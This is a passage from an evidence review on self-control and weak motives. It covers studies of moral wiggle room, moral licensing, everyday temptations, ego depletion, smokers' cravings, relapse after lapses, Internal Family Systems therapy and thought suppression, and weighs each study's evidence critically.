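People with a reserve of two skips a week missed three days on average, one more than the reserve covered. But they missed fewer days than people with no reserve, and they recovered faster, though only after misses for which they used a skip. Using the skip might have helped, or the people who bothered to click the button might have been more committed anyway.

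Sharif and Shu avoided part of this problem in a larger online experiment by choosing at random who would fail. They gave 1,206 people a series of word puzzles and made the second one too hard for some of them. People with a strict goal tried an average of 1.5 more puzzles after failing and 2.0 after succeeding. Those with a spare point tried 2.0 either way, so the failure did not discourage them. Compared with people who had an easier goal, however, their advantage was about as large after success as after failure. A reserve may therefore make people more persistent in general rather than specifically repair the damage from a lapse.

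Nobody knows how large a reserve can get before it stops working, and Sharif told Knowledge at Wharton that this was the next thing to study. In all these experiments, the researchers set the limits of the concession by filling the plate, choosing the date of the free day and counting the skips. Ainslie expects concessions to grow when people have to set the limits themselves, like a dieter alone with a tub of ice cream who must decide where one scoop ends.

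### Concern that people avoid having to act on

The concern most people have for a stranger they will never meet is a closer human parallel to slight kindness than the wish for ice cream, which is not a weak motive. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, studied how this concern affects people's choices when they can avoid finding out whether they are doing harm.

In the basic version, each person chose either $6 for herself and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each of them. Of the 19 people, 74 per cent chose the equal split, giving up a dollar so that the stranger would get four more. In another version, people knew they would get $6 from one option and $5 from the other, but not what the stranger would get. The $6 option was equally likely to give the stranger $1 or $5, and people could find out which by clicking a button, for free.

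Forty-four per cent did not click the button. Among the 16 people for whom the $6 option harmed the stranger, only 38 per cent chose the equal split. If only the people who would have been selfish anyway, about a quarter, had skipped the button, the share choosing the equal split would have stayed at about 74 per cent. So some of the people who did not look would have been fair if they had known the consequences.

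These groups were tiny, and later experiments found a smaller effect. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. Forty per cent of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices would affect others. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could stay ignorant than when they received the information automatically. This suggests that for roughly one person in six, concern for others decided the choice only if they had the information.

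Vu and colleagues also found that people who chose to learn the consequences were more generous than those who received the information automatically, by about 7 percentage points, as one would expect if more generous people choose to find out. This difference doesn't show whether those who chose not to learn them were avoiding guilt or simply weren't curious. Vu favours the guilt explanation, and warns that moralising may threaten people's self-image and so encourage them to avoid the information. Vu suggests making the ethical option the default instead, which would help a weak concern because it would no longer have to make the person do anything.

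Outside the laboratory, people sometimes go to some trouble to avoid a request. Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017), in *Avoiding the Ask*, placed Salvation Army collectors at one or both main entrances of a supermarket before Christmas. The collectors either rang a bell without speaking or rang it and asked passers-by to give. Shoppers did little to avoid a collector who didn't speak. When the collector asked, about a third of those who would have used that entrance went another way, yet asking still raised giving by more than half.

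People gave more when collectors stood at both entrances and were hard to avoid, so at least some of the shoppers who went round would have given, rather than awkwardly refused, if someone had asked them. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that these shoppers kept away because they knew the request would arouse their sympathy. If so, they were suppressing a motive that might otherwise have led them to give.

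People in Khan and Dhar's experiments gave in because they expected to behave better the following week, but the shopper who uses the side door need not promise herself anything. Her concern for the poor may be just as strong as it was before she saw the collector, but it doesn't lead her to give because she never has to choose whether to.

### Good deeds as an excuse

A moral motive might also weaken once it has been partly satisfied. Psychologists call it moral licensing when a good act makes a person more likely to behave worse afterwards. The concession would then be to the moral motive, rather than to the selfish one as usual. For example, a small donation in the morning would satisfy a person's conscience, and they would then resist selfish impulses less in the afternoon.

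In an experiment reported in *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* (Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin, 2009), students wrote a story about themselves and then had a chance to give to charity. Those who had to use words such as "caring" and "generous" offered an average of $1.07, compared with $2.71 for those who used neutral words and $5.30 for those who used words such as "selfish". These averages were very uncertain because the three groups had only 46 students in total. Blanken and colleagues later tried three times to replicate the experiments and failed.

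The first reviews of the literature were nevertheless encouraging. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect of this size, a random person who has just had a chance to feel virtuous will behave worse than a random person who has not about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch reported almost the same average in 2017.

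These averages were probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, reanalysed the literature using two methods of correcting for this bias. One reduced the effect to 0.18 and the other to −0.05, which is effectively zero. The methods make different assumptions about which studies go unpublished, so the true average could be anywhere from a small effect to none.

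A newer review by Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, helps to explain the mixed results. It combined 111 experiments with 19,335 participants and found an average effect of 0.18. The effect was 0.61 when someone else had observed the initial good deed and 0.14 when nobody had. A reanalysis that accounted for publication bias found strong support for licensing only in the observed cases.

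People's reputations therefore seem to matter more here than their consciences. If a good deed satisfied a person's concern for others, it should do so whether or not anyone was watching. The story-writing experiment could not have satisfied that concern, because writing about one's own generosity doesn't help anybody. It could only have changed how the students saw themselves or thought they looked to others.

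### Paid off, never triggered or only for show

Weak concern for others can thus fail to affect a choice for several reasons. A small good deed may have already satisfied it. It may be real but inactive because nothing has triggered it, as with someone who never clicks the button. Or the person may have no such concern and be generous only to look good. Giving the person better information would help the stranger if the concern is inactive, but not if it doesn't exist.

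An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping every choice private. It would randomize whether the harm is plainly visible or hidden until the participant presses a button, and whether the participant first does a small but real kindness for someone else. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Nature of the concern | Harm visible | Harm behind a button | Harm visible, after a small kindness |
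|---|---|---|---|
| Real, but easily paid off | Generous | Generous, because clicking is free | Less generous |
| Real, but inactive until triggered | Generous | Less generous | Generous |
| Only a wish to look good to others | Selfish | Selfish | Selfish |

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, have already carried out part of this experiment. They repeated the button experiment under double-blind conditions, which are meant to keep even the experimenters from knowing who chose what. People were still less fair when they could stay ignorant. A wish to impress others can't easily explain this, because people don't need an excuse when nobody knows what they chose. Together with the weak licensing effect for unobserved good deeds, this result makes it more plausible that the moral concern is inactive than that a good deed has satisfied it.

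But people can still want to look good to themselves in private. Someone who wants to think of herself as fair would also choose the equal split when the harm is visible and avoid the button when it is hidden. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes a different experiment by Dana and colleagues that is more useful here. Two people decided at the same time, and the stranger got only $1 if both chose the selfish option. If either chose the fair option, everyone got $5.

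Each person's choice affected the outcome only if the other person chose selfishly. In that case, she had to decide whether to give up $1 so that the stranger would get $4 more, much as someone deciding alone did. Someone who cared only about how much she and the stranger received should therefore have chosen as she would have alone. But 65 per cent chose the selfish option, compared with 26 per cent of those who decided alone. Sharing the responsibility seems to have made people more comfortable choosing selfishly. Being in a group may also make it easier to stay ignorant, since *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* argues that people can hold on to biased beliefs more easily when all their peers share them.

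The design's one flaw is that a fair choice could also take a dollar away from the other decider, which a kind person might not want to do. A computer could replace the second person, carrying out the participant's choice one time in ten and otherwise paying fixed amounts that she can't affect. On average, the fair option would then cost her 10 cents and give the stranger 40 cents, the same rate of exchange as before. If people who have seen the harm choose differently when their choice rarely counts, they must care about something besides the money, such as what the choice would show about them. If they choose the same, and become less fair only when the harm is hidden behind a button, they most likely have a real concern that needs something to trigger it.

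## Resisted desires and lapses in daily life

In the laboratory, researchers decide when a temptation appears and how long it lasts, so psychologists use experience sampling to find out how often motives conflict in ordinary life. They signal people at random moments and ask what they are feeling and doing. For *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012) gave 205 adults in and around the German city of Würzburg a handheld device that went off seven times a day for a week. Each time, participants reported any desire they felt then or had felt in the past half hour, how strong it was, whether it conflicted with their other goals, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it.

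Participants reported 7,827 desires, most often for food (28 per cent) and sleep (10 per cent). Of these desires, 47 per cent conflicted at least mildly with another goal, and people tried to resist 42 per cent. They acted on 70 per cent of the desires they did not resist and 17 per cent of those they did. People therefore tried to resist but gave in about 570 times, or nearly three times each on average over the week.

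When people tried to resist a desire, they acted on it more often if it was strong. They acted on resisted desires with the top rating, "irresistible", about 26 per cent of the time, and even on those with the lowest rating an estimated 11 per cent of the time. But Hofmann and colleagues counted a desire as enacted if the person acted on it at all, so eating one square of chocolate counted the same as eating the whole bar. When people acted on a weak desire, they may sometimes have made only a small concession, and at other times the opposing goal may have been even weaker.

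Resistance may also be less effective than it looks. A person who has just eaten cake may decide that she wasn't really trying to resist it, and someone who reports resisting successfully may give in ten minutes later. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge the second problem.

Circumstances made a large difference to whether people resisted a desire and whether resisting worked. When people were very drunk, resisting reduced the chance of acting on a desire only from 66 to 55 per cent. People were also less likely to resist when others around them were already doing what they wanted to do (28 per cent, compared with 38 per cent otherwise). A motive that usually loses can therefore win without becoming stronger, because something has weakened the resistance to it.

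### People who seldom have to resist

Participants who scored high on a self-control questionnaire were about as likely as low scorers to give in when they resisted a desire. They resisted less often (35 per cent of desires, compared with 42 per cent) and had weaker desires and fewer conflicts. To check whether high scorers were just less troubled by the same desires, the researchers asked 69 other people to rate how problematic each kind of desire usually is. By these ratings, high scorers tended to have less problematic desires, although the correlation was small (−0.20).

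Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, also describe people high in self-control as having fewer conflicts, but not necessarily as better at resisting in the moment. They cite an experiment in which such people ate more unhealthy snacks than others after a task that required self-control. This fits Inzlicht and Friese's view that successful people rely more on routines than on willpower. A dieter who keeps no ice cream at home has no struggle to report in the evening. She would report the same thing whether her wish for ice cream was weak or was strong but had no occasion to arise.

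Newer studies classify these conflicts differently. *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts* distinguishes resisting a temptation from making oneself start or continue something unpleasant. In the second case, self-control has to support the motive for acting, such as the wish to go for a run. *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* uses questions much like those in Würzburg, with eight signals a day. So does *No evidence for a reciprocal relationship*, but it counts a failure whenever someone acts on a conflicting desire, whether or not they tried to resist. Its failure rates therefore aren't comparable with Würzburg's 17 per cent.

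### Whether resistance uses up willpower

The theory of ego depletion holds that self-control draws on a limited supply of willpower, so resisting one desire makes the next harder to resist. If so, a motive that usually loses would have its best chance after a day of self-denial. In *Ego Depletion*, Baumgart and Rahal trace the theory to four experiments that the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues published in 1998. In the best known, students sat near freshly baked chocolate biscuits. Those allowed to eat only radishes gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about eight minutes, while those who had eaten the sweets kept going for about nineteen.

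The Würzburg records seemed to show the same thing. According to the University of Chicago's *Study finds lure of entertainment, work hard for people to resist*, the more often and recently people had resisted a desire, the less successfully they resisted the next one. But people who have just resisted several desires may simply be facing more temptation than usual, which could also explain why they give in. To show that resisting one desire makes the next harder to resist, researchers have to randomly assign some people to exert self-control first.

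Hundreds of published experiments found an ego-depletion effect, but *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards* notes that the effect was negligible in recent meta-analyses that corrected for publication bias. Groups of laboratories then ran the same experiments together. The first large attempt, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), involved 23 laboratories. Discover Magazine reported that it found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

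Baumeister objected that the first task was too short and had not tired people out. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tried to meet such objections by having experts on depletion suggest the tasks. At 36 laboratories, people crossed out letters or wrote a story, with either easy or difficult instructions. They then worked on unsolvable puzzles or answered questions that required careful estimates. Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, used a much longer first task. People spent 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding test that required looking away from a signal instead of towards it. They then had to respond to some signals and hold back on others.

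| Study | People analysed | First task | Size of effect, in standard deviations | Chance that a random depleted person does worse than a random undepleted one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 replication | 2,141 | Short computer task | 0.04 | 51% |
| Vohs and colleagues | 2,463 | Crossing out letters or writing a story | 0.06 | 52% |
| Dang and colleagues | 2,078 | Looking away from signals for 30–40 minutes | 0.31 to 0.35 | 59–60% |

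In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister argues that the newest result should settle the debate over ego depletion. He calls an earlier replication "perfectly mixed" because the effect was significant under one analysis but not another. This description matches the study by Vohs and colleagues, who found no significant effect after excluding 30 per cent of participants under rules set in advance, but found one when they included everyone. That effect was only 0.08 standard deviations, which is too small to make much difference to someone on a diet.

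The result from Dang and colleagues is much harder to dismiss because it was consistent across 14 samples. It shows that a long, demanding task makes people worse at a later one, though not necessarily because they have used up a supply of anything. The theory has also changed. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024) emphasises that people conserve their energy before it runs out, and Baumeister says that a good incentive can restore a depleted person's performance. This makes depletion hard to distinguish from ordinary fatigue. Michael Inzlicht, a long-standing critic, says the new task looks more like the ones laboratories use to produce fatigue.

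Half an hour of continuous effort is also unlike most everyday resistance. The typical desire in Würzburg had lasted 16 to 20 minutes when people reported it, and they were presumably not fighting it throughout. There is little reason to think that refusing a biscuit at four o'clock will make a dieter give in to ice cream at ten, though an exhausting day at work may well make her more likely to.

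### Cravings that come and go with opportunity

A motive can also subside without a struggle. Ainslie's examples are Orthodox Jews on the Sabbath and flight attendants during flights, both from studies by the psychologist Reuven Dar and his colleagues. In the Sabbath study, twenty heavy smokers reported their cravings over the previous 24 hours on three occasions: a workday when they smoked as usual, a Sabbath (when they never smoked), and a workday when they had to abstain for the study.

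In one study, smokers who observed the Sabbath craved cigarettes less on that day than on a workday when they smoked or a workday when they abstained. The comparison with the workday of abstinence matters most because they went without cigarettes on both days, but a lifelong religious rule forbade smoking only on the Sabbath. A smoker may also spend the Sabbath with his family and see nobody else smoke, so the study can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of these surroundings.

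The flight attendants provide better evidence on this point, because a cabin looks much the same throughout a flight. Frenk and Dar (2011), in *If the data contradict the theory, throw out the data*, report that craving depended more on the time left until landing than on how long the attendants had gone without smoking. If so, an attendant four hours into a five-hour flight should crave a cigarette more than one four hours into a twelve-hour flight. Ainslie's summary was slightly too strong, because the attendants did feel cravings in the air. These cravings grew as the chance to smoke came closer, as a theory based on delay would predict.

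Frenk and Dar use these findings to argue that nicotine is not what makes smoking addictive, which contradicts the US Surgeon General. Both have received consulting fees from Imperial Tobacco, though they say that only academic funds supported their research. The findings matter here even if nicotine does cause the addiction, because the smokers' cravings were low at a time when their nicotine levels must have been falling.

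Abstaining every Sabbath doesn't seem to weaken the desire to smoke. A later Israeli study found that Orthodox smokers were as addicted as other smokers and had similar cravings on weekdays after a night without cigarettes. Yet they had few withdrawal symptoms during the 25 hours of the Sabbath.

These smokers also knew when they would next be able to smoke. Being allowed to smoke on the other six days could be seen as a generous concession, and a smoker who quits for good gets no such concession. According to the Surgeon General's report, withdrawal symptoms usually peak within the first week and take two to four weeks to fade. A rule that reduces a craving for a day might therefore do less for someone who has to follow it forever.

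### When one lapse leads to another

Clinicians have long noticed that people who break a vow of abstinence often go much further than the first drink or cigarette. The psychologist Alan Marlatt called this the abstinence violation effect. In his account, a person who lapses blames a lasting weakness in herself, feels guilty and loses confidence that she can abstain, so she stops trying. Ainslie's theory also predicts this, because a lapse damages the expectation that kept the rule going. The main rival explanation is that the first drink sets off a chemical craving for the next.

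Marlatt, Demming and Reid tested the physical explanation in 1973 with 32 alcoholics who were still drinking and 32 social drinkers. They told half of each group to expect vodka and tonic, and the other half to expect only tonic. In each case, half got what they expected and half got the other drink. People drank more if they believed the drink contained alcohol, and whether it did made no significant difference.

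This is strong evidence against the idea that a small amount of alcohol makes an alcoholic lose control for purely physical reasons. It is weaker evidence for the abstinence violation effect, because none of the alcoholics was abstaining, so they had no vow to break, and the social drinkers also drank more when they believed they were drinking alcohol. People who enjoy alcohol may simply drink more of what they think is alcohol.

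Believing that one has had a drug can also reduce the desire for it. *The Influence of Placebo Effect on Craving and Cognitive Performance*, a systematic review, describes experiments in which smokers who expected nicotine felt less urge to smoke, whether or not they received any. Someone who is trying to abstain might find the same belief both satisfying and discouraging, and an experiment would need to include such people to see which effect was larger.

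The best-known evidence from dieters is Herman and Mack's 1975 experiment. Students drank no milkshake, one or two, and then ate as much ice cream as they liked in what they thought was a taste test. As expected, those who weren't watching their weight ate less after a milkshake, but those who habitually restrained their eating ate more. Later researchers called this the "what-the-hell effect". However, the experimenters had told the students to drink the milkshakes, so the students had little reason to blame themselves and may have concluded only that the day's diet was already ruined.

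The effect is harder to find outside the laboratory. Tomiyama and colleagues (2009) had people record what they ate and found that dieters did not overeat after breaking their diets. Evidence from drinkers gives the effect more support. Muraven and colleagues (2005) found that people who felt worse about exceeding their own limit one night tended to drink more the next, though those who felt worst may also have had the most serious drinking problems.

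The evidence from smokers is mixed. Shiffman and colleagues (1996) asked people who were giving up smoking to record each lapse on a handheld computer soon after it happened. Guilt and self-blame after the first lapse mostly did not predict who went on to relapse. In a later analysis of smokers' repeated lapses, Kirchner, Shiffman and Wileyto (2012) found more support for a gradual version of the effect, in which losing confidence after lapses made further lapses more likely.

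*No evidence for a reciprocal relationship* measured everyday self-control failures over a much longer period, at the start, after three years and after six. It found no evidence that these failures and addictive behaviour made each other worse, which counts against a slow spiral from small daily failures into addiction. But measurements taken three years apart can show little about the hours after a lapse, when the abstinence violation effect should appear.

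### What diaries and relapse records miss

Lapses can seem to cause further lapses even when they don't. Suppose that half of a group of smokers give in to 5 per cent of their cravings and the other half to 29 per cent, and that giving in never affects what a smoker does next. Overall, they give in 17 per cent of the time, but in their pooled records the chance of a lapse is 25 per cent right after another lapse and 15 per cent right after a resisted craving. The difference arises only because the smokers who have just lapsed are mostly the ones who lapse often.

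Researchers can avoid this by comparing the same person at different times, but a bad week at work might still cause both the first lapse and the second. The most convincing method is to assign lapses at random, as Sharif and Shu did by making a puzzle too hard for some people, but it would be unethical to make recovering alcoholics lapse by giving them alcohol.

Relapse records also depend on whom they include. People who give up smoking without help never appear in a clinic's files, and people who are doing badly may stop answering researchers' questions. In the six-year study, the number of people taking part in the experience sampling fell from 331 at the start to 170 at the end. The Würzburg sample was also unusual, since 73 per cent were students and the average age was 25.

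Self-reports also introduce distortions. In Würzburg, women reported slightly more conflict than men, although outside raters judged women's desires less problematic. People who felt entitled to special treatment reported less conflict, although their desires were, if anything, more problematic. So whether people report a conflict depends partly on how readily they see their desires as a problem. Long questionnaires may also tempt people to deny having any desire or conflict, because that often lets them skip further questions. *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts* reduces this temptation by asking people who report no conflict a few other questions instead.

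Experience sampling is also poorly suited to studying motives that people rarely act on. The Würzburg questions covered the half hour before each of seven signals, or about a quarter of a 14-hour day. If someone has one brief lapse a month during those 14-hour days, a week of sampling has about one chance in 17 of catching it. A motive that someone acts on once a year would almost never show up, and if it did, it would look the same in the record as one acted on every week. The device's list of desires also had no category for wanting to help a stranger, so the study can't be used to estimate how often people feel a kind impulse and override it.

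## Parts therapy and the suppression of unwanted thoughts

Motives that people rarely act on come up more often in psychotherapy than in a week of diary entries, because patients talk to their therapists for months. Some therapists describe such motives as parts, or sub-personalities with their own aims and feelings, and try to settle conflicts among them by negotiation. The best-known therapy of this kind is Internal Family Systems (IFS), which the family therapist Richard Schwartz began to develop in the early 1980s.

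As McAllen (2025) recounts in *The Rapid and Dubious Rise of the Internet's New Favorite Therapy*, Schwartz tried to cure young people of bulimia by changing how their families got along. It didn't work, so he asked the patients why. They told him that when something bad happened, an inner critic attacked them. The attack made another part of them feel worthless and lonely, and that feeling was so dreadful that they binged to escape it.

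### How Internal Family Systems works

IFS sorts parts into three groups, according to the Center for Self Leadership's *Basic Assumptions of the IFS Model*. Exiles are young parts that have been through trauma, and the other parts shut them away so the person doesn't feel their pain. Managers run daily life and try to prevent anything that might stir up an exile, for example by striving, criticising or looking after everyone else. Firefighters act when an exile's feelings break through anyway, and suppress them with drink, self-harm or a binge. In the bulimia patients' story, the critic is a manager, the worthless part is an exile, and a firefighter causes the binge.

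Schwartz also holds that everyone has a calm, curious and compassionate Self, which is not one of the parts, and that trauma does not damage it. The therapy aims to put the Self in charge, so that the parts advise it and accept its decisions. IFS therapists do not regard any part as bad or try to get rid of it.

Ally, Tobiasz Veltz and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems*, divide the treatment into two phases, unblending and unburdening. Suppose the dieter sees an IFS therapist about eating ice cream late at night. In the unblending phase, the therapist asks her to notice the urge, find where she feels it in her body, and say how she feels towards it. If she hates it, the therapist treats the hatred as another part and asks about that. They continue until she can look at the urge with some sympathy, as something other than her whole self.

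The therapist then has her ask the urge what it is afraid would happen if it stopped. It might answer that she would lie awake feeling that nobody wants her. Before proposing any change, the therapist explains how they could work without that happening, negotiates the pace, and agrees on a signal the part can give if they are going too fast. The Center for Self Leadership lists working with an exile too early as a common mistake. When the protective parts are ready, the dieter revisits the painful memories in her imagination, accompanied by the Self. This step is called unburdening, and afterwards the urge should have less to protect her from.

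Other therapists work with inner conflict in simpler ways. In two-chair work, which comes from Gestalt therapy, a client moves between two chairs and speaks for a different side of the conflict from each, which lets the client answer a harsh inner critic. Schema therapists speak of modes, states that a person moves in and out of. The review *Positive constructs in schema therapy* discusses two of the more pleasant modes, the "healthy adult" and the "happy child". The healthy adult resembles Schwartz's Self, but schema therapists usually try to build it up, while IFS therapists assume it is already there.

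### A part that loses

IFS makes the strong claim that a part the others overrule comes back in a more extreme form, while a part that gets a hearing will accept less. According to the Center for Self Leadership, exiles can become more and more desperate, and parts that have lost trust in the Self may take over. On this view, a suppressed part should take control from time to time, while a small concession can be enough to satisfy that part.

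In IFS, a part needs no reward to survive, and refusing it makes it stronger. Ainslie's interests should behave in almost the opposite way because they need reward to survive, so eating an occasional tub of ice cream would keep a dieter's wish for it alive. Orthodox smokers have weaker cravings on the Sabbath, when they are forbidden to smoke, which shows that firmly refusing a desire does not always strengthen it.

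The two theories also disagree about what a concession has to include. Ainslie would expect a concession to the ice cream interest to include some ice cream. An IFS therapist would say that the urge keeps a painful feeling away, so relieving that feeling could satisfy the urge without any ice cream. Both could be right about different people, since some dieters eat ice cream for comfort and others because they like it. The theories differ more deeply about who is in charge. In IFS, the Self looks rather like the monarch that Ainslie and Monterosso rejected, though much kinder.

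### What the trials found

*A randomized controlled trial of an internal family systems-based psychotherapeutic intervention* (Shadick, Sowell and colleagues, 2013) reports one of the few controlled trials of IFS. The researchers randomly assigned 39 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to nine months of IFS and 40 to receive information about arthritis by post. At the end, the IFS patients had less pain and better physical function than the others, by a little over half a standard deviation. A year later they still reported less joint pain and fewer symptoms of depression.

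The IFS patients showed no lasting improvement in anxiety or disease activity. Rheumatologists who did not know which treatment a patient had received assessed the disease, while patients reported their own pain and depression. Less pain is a real benefit even if the joints are no better. But nine months of attention, which a leaflet in the post does not provide, could also have made patients feel better or want to report that they did. Schwartz was one of the researchers.

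He also worked on a study by Hodgdon and colleagues (2022), who treated adults with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) after several kinds of childhood trauma. Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene (2024), in *Internal Family Systems*, count it among only three studies that offered some support for the therapy. However, the study's registry entry, Justice Resource Institute's *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Internal Family Systems (IFS) Therapy*, lists 16 weeks of IFS as the only treatment, so without a comparison group we can't tell how many of the patients would have improved anyway.

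IFS has not outperformed another active treatment in the trials so far. In *Internal family systems*, Matuschak cites a study by Haddock and colleagues that compared IFS with cognitive behavioural therapy in 37 women. Depression declined under both treatments, with no significant difference. In *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment*, Joss, Comeau and colleagues (2026) assigned 60 people with PTSD to either an IFS programme called PARTS or a nature-based stress-reduction programme. Each programme had 16 weekly group sessions and eight individual ones. The IFS patients attended more sessions and were more satisfied, but PTSD symptoms fell in both groups and did not differ significantly.

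A trial of this size would probably detect a difference of three-quarters of a standard deviation but could easily miss a smaller one, so IFS might still be somewhat better or worse. IFS Institute's *New Research Milestone* describes the improvement in both groups as large and says the institute's non-profit partner paid for the study.

Other results compare the same patients before and after IFS, with no comparison group. *Efficacy of an Online, Group-Based Internal Family Systems (IFS) Intervention* (Tobiasz Veltz, 2025) pooled four studies with 76 participants and found that the different kinds of PTSD symptom fell by 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations, with wide margins of error. People tend to seek treatment when they feel at their worst, so some would have improved without it.

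The study closest to the problem of self-control is *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention* (Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues, 2025), which followed ten adults with both PTSD and an addiction. Their cravings declined over the 12-week programme, but again nobody received a different treatment for comparison. The American Psychological Association told McAllen that IFS needed much more research before the association could make a recommendation about using it for PTSD.

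### Why recovery does not show that parts bargain

Even if IFS clearly worked, that would not show that people's parts are real and not metaphors, as Schwartz insists, or that the parts strike deals. A patient who talks to her "critic" is also doing several other things that might help. She treats herself kindly, steps back from her thoughts, and, during unburdening, faces memories she usually avoids. Ally and colleagues themselves describe unburdening as a form of imaginal exposure, a standard technique in which patients deliberately call up what frightens them.

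Their 2026 study shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. Thirty patients enrolled in the PARTS programme and 24 completed the study. Their PTSD scores fell by about 0.6 standard deviations, or roughly 9 points on an 80-point scale. Patients who became more compassionate towards themselves, and better at seeing their thoughts from a distance, tended to improve more, which could happen without any bargain. But the researchers measured everything at the same two times, so they could not tell whether compassion eased the symptoms or milder symptoms made patients more compassionate. They also had no control group, and they say they cannot attribute the change to the treatment.

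A better test would randomly assign patients to one of two versions of the therapy. Both would include the same exercises in compassion and work on memories, but only one would include asking parts what they fear and reaching agreements with them. The researchers would record each agreement, such as no binges on weeknights in return for ten minutes of attention to the lonely feeling every evening. If parts bargain, patients who made agreements should keep to them more often than patients who merely set themselves the same goal. None of the trials described here tested this.

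### Suggestion and harm

The evidence for parts comes largely from what patients report when a therapist asks them to look for parts. Astral Codex Ten's *What Is Going On In IFS?* explains that patients are supposed to discover a part, not make one up, and to find out whether it accepts a bargain instead of deciding for it. But patients may find it hard to tell whether they are discovering an answer or inventing it. When McAllen told Schwartz in an interview that IFS seemed doubtful, Schwartz asked to speak to the sceptical part and suggested that McAllen ask it what it feared. McAllen tried to wait for an answer but instead wondered whether Schwartz was expecting something profound. A patient more eager to please might have made up a profound answer.

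If a therapist's expectations can shape the answers, they might also shape memories. Brownstone and colleagues note that former clients have sued IFS practitioners over false memories. They also worry about people with psychosis, whom the existing trials left out, because speaking as separate parts could confuse someone who already has trouble telling what is real. Treatment for severe dissociation, in which a person's experiences or sense of self become disconnected, usually aims to reconnect them, and they fear that IFS could make the disconnection worse. A notice from DB Recovery Resources, *Internal Family Systems therapy* (2026), points to a Vox article about the further risk that the therapy might harm clients "epistemically", that is, in their ability to know what is true.

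The most serious allegations concern the Castlewood Treatment Center, which New York Magazine linked to IFS. In its *Response to New York Magazine Article*, the IFS Institute said the alleged conduct, including bullying and imposing the therapists' agenda, was contrary to IFS principles. It said Schwartz had been a consultant and staff trainer at Castlewood, but none of the lawsuits named him. It also said IFS does not accept recovered memories as fact without corroboration.

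Nobody knows how often IFS harms people. Brownstone and colleagues rely partly on their own clinical observations, which can't establish a rate. The 2026 study by Ally and colleagues reported no adverse events, but only 26 people started the group. If IFS harmed one patient in nine, a group that size would still have about a 5 per cent chance of showing no harm.

### Whether suppressed thoughts return

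The idea that overruled parts come back resembles an older claim about thoughts, which researchers can test without assuming that parts exist. In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues asked people not to think about a white bear. In the standard version of the experiment, one group tries to suppress the thought for several minutes and signals whenever it comes to mind. Afterwards, everyone may think about anything. Wegner found that people who had suppressed the thought then had it more often than people who hadn't, and he called this a rebound.

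In Wegner's explanation, suppression involves two mental processes. One is an effortful search for something else to think about, and the other is an almost effortless check for whether the white bear has appeared. The checking leaves the thought easy to recall when the effort stops. This would make suppression self-defeating, and many therapists concluded that patients should not attempt it.

The evidence for the rebound is weak. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) reviews three meta-analyses that found a small to medium effect on average. But in the most recent one, 46 per cent of the results went in the opposite direction, close to the half expected if suppression made no difference afterwards. When the researchers corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, the rebound was no longer statistically significant.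 People did think about the target less while they were trying to suppress it, and that finding remained after the correction. The main exception was when they had to do something else demanding at the same time.

A second type of experiment suggests that suppression can have the lasting effect people want. Participants learn pairs of words and then see the first word of most of the pairs again. For some of these they have to recall the second word, and for others keep it out of mind. In a later test, they remember the suppressed words less well than words from pairs they had not seen since learning them. This happens even when the experimenters pay them for each correct answer, so they are probably not just holding back answers. Two meta-analyses found a small to moderate effect in healthy people, but one of them found no significant effect in people with psychological disorders or symptoms.

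That difference may explain why therapists and experimenters disagree. Patients with PTSD or obsessive-compulsive disorder have intrusive thoughts despite trying hard to suppress them, and treatments that make them face the thoughts often help. A therapist who sees such patients could easily conclude that suppression causes intrusions, but it could equally be that people who are bad at suppression are more likely to become patients.

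The most widely used questionnaire on thought suppression measures having unwanted thoughts as well as trying to suppress them, so people with many unwanted thoughts score high whether or not they try to suppress them. When Nosen and Woody separated the two in a questionnaire about smoking, people who had tried and failed to quit reported more unwanted thoughts than those who had succeeded, but no more suppression.

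Attending to a painful experience isn't always better than leaving it alone, either. Counsellors used to have people talk through a traumatic event soon after it happened, to prevent PTSD. Niczyporuk reports that trials found this debriefing ineffective or even harmful, and that the World Health Organization does not recommend it. IFS therapists could reply that debriefing worked with an exile too early, but the result still counts against any general rule that a distressing thought needs attention.

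### Training people to suppress their fears

*Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* (Mamat and Anderson, 2023) is the most direct test of whether suppression harms people. During the pandemic, 120 adults in 16 countries listed feared, neutral and hopeful future events and gave each a cue word. They then trained online for three days. When certain cues appeared, they had to recognise the event and stop themselves from imagining it for four seconds. They did this 36 times for each of these cues. Mamat and Anderson randomly assigned 61 people to suppress feared events and 59 to suppress neutral ones.

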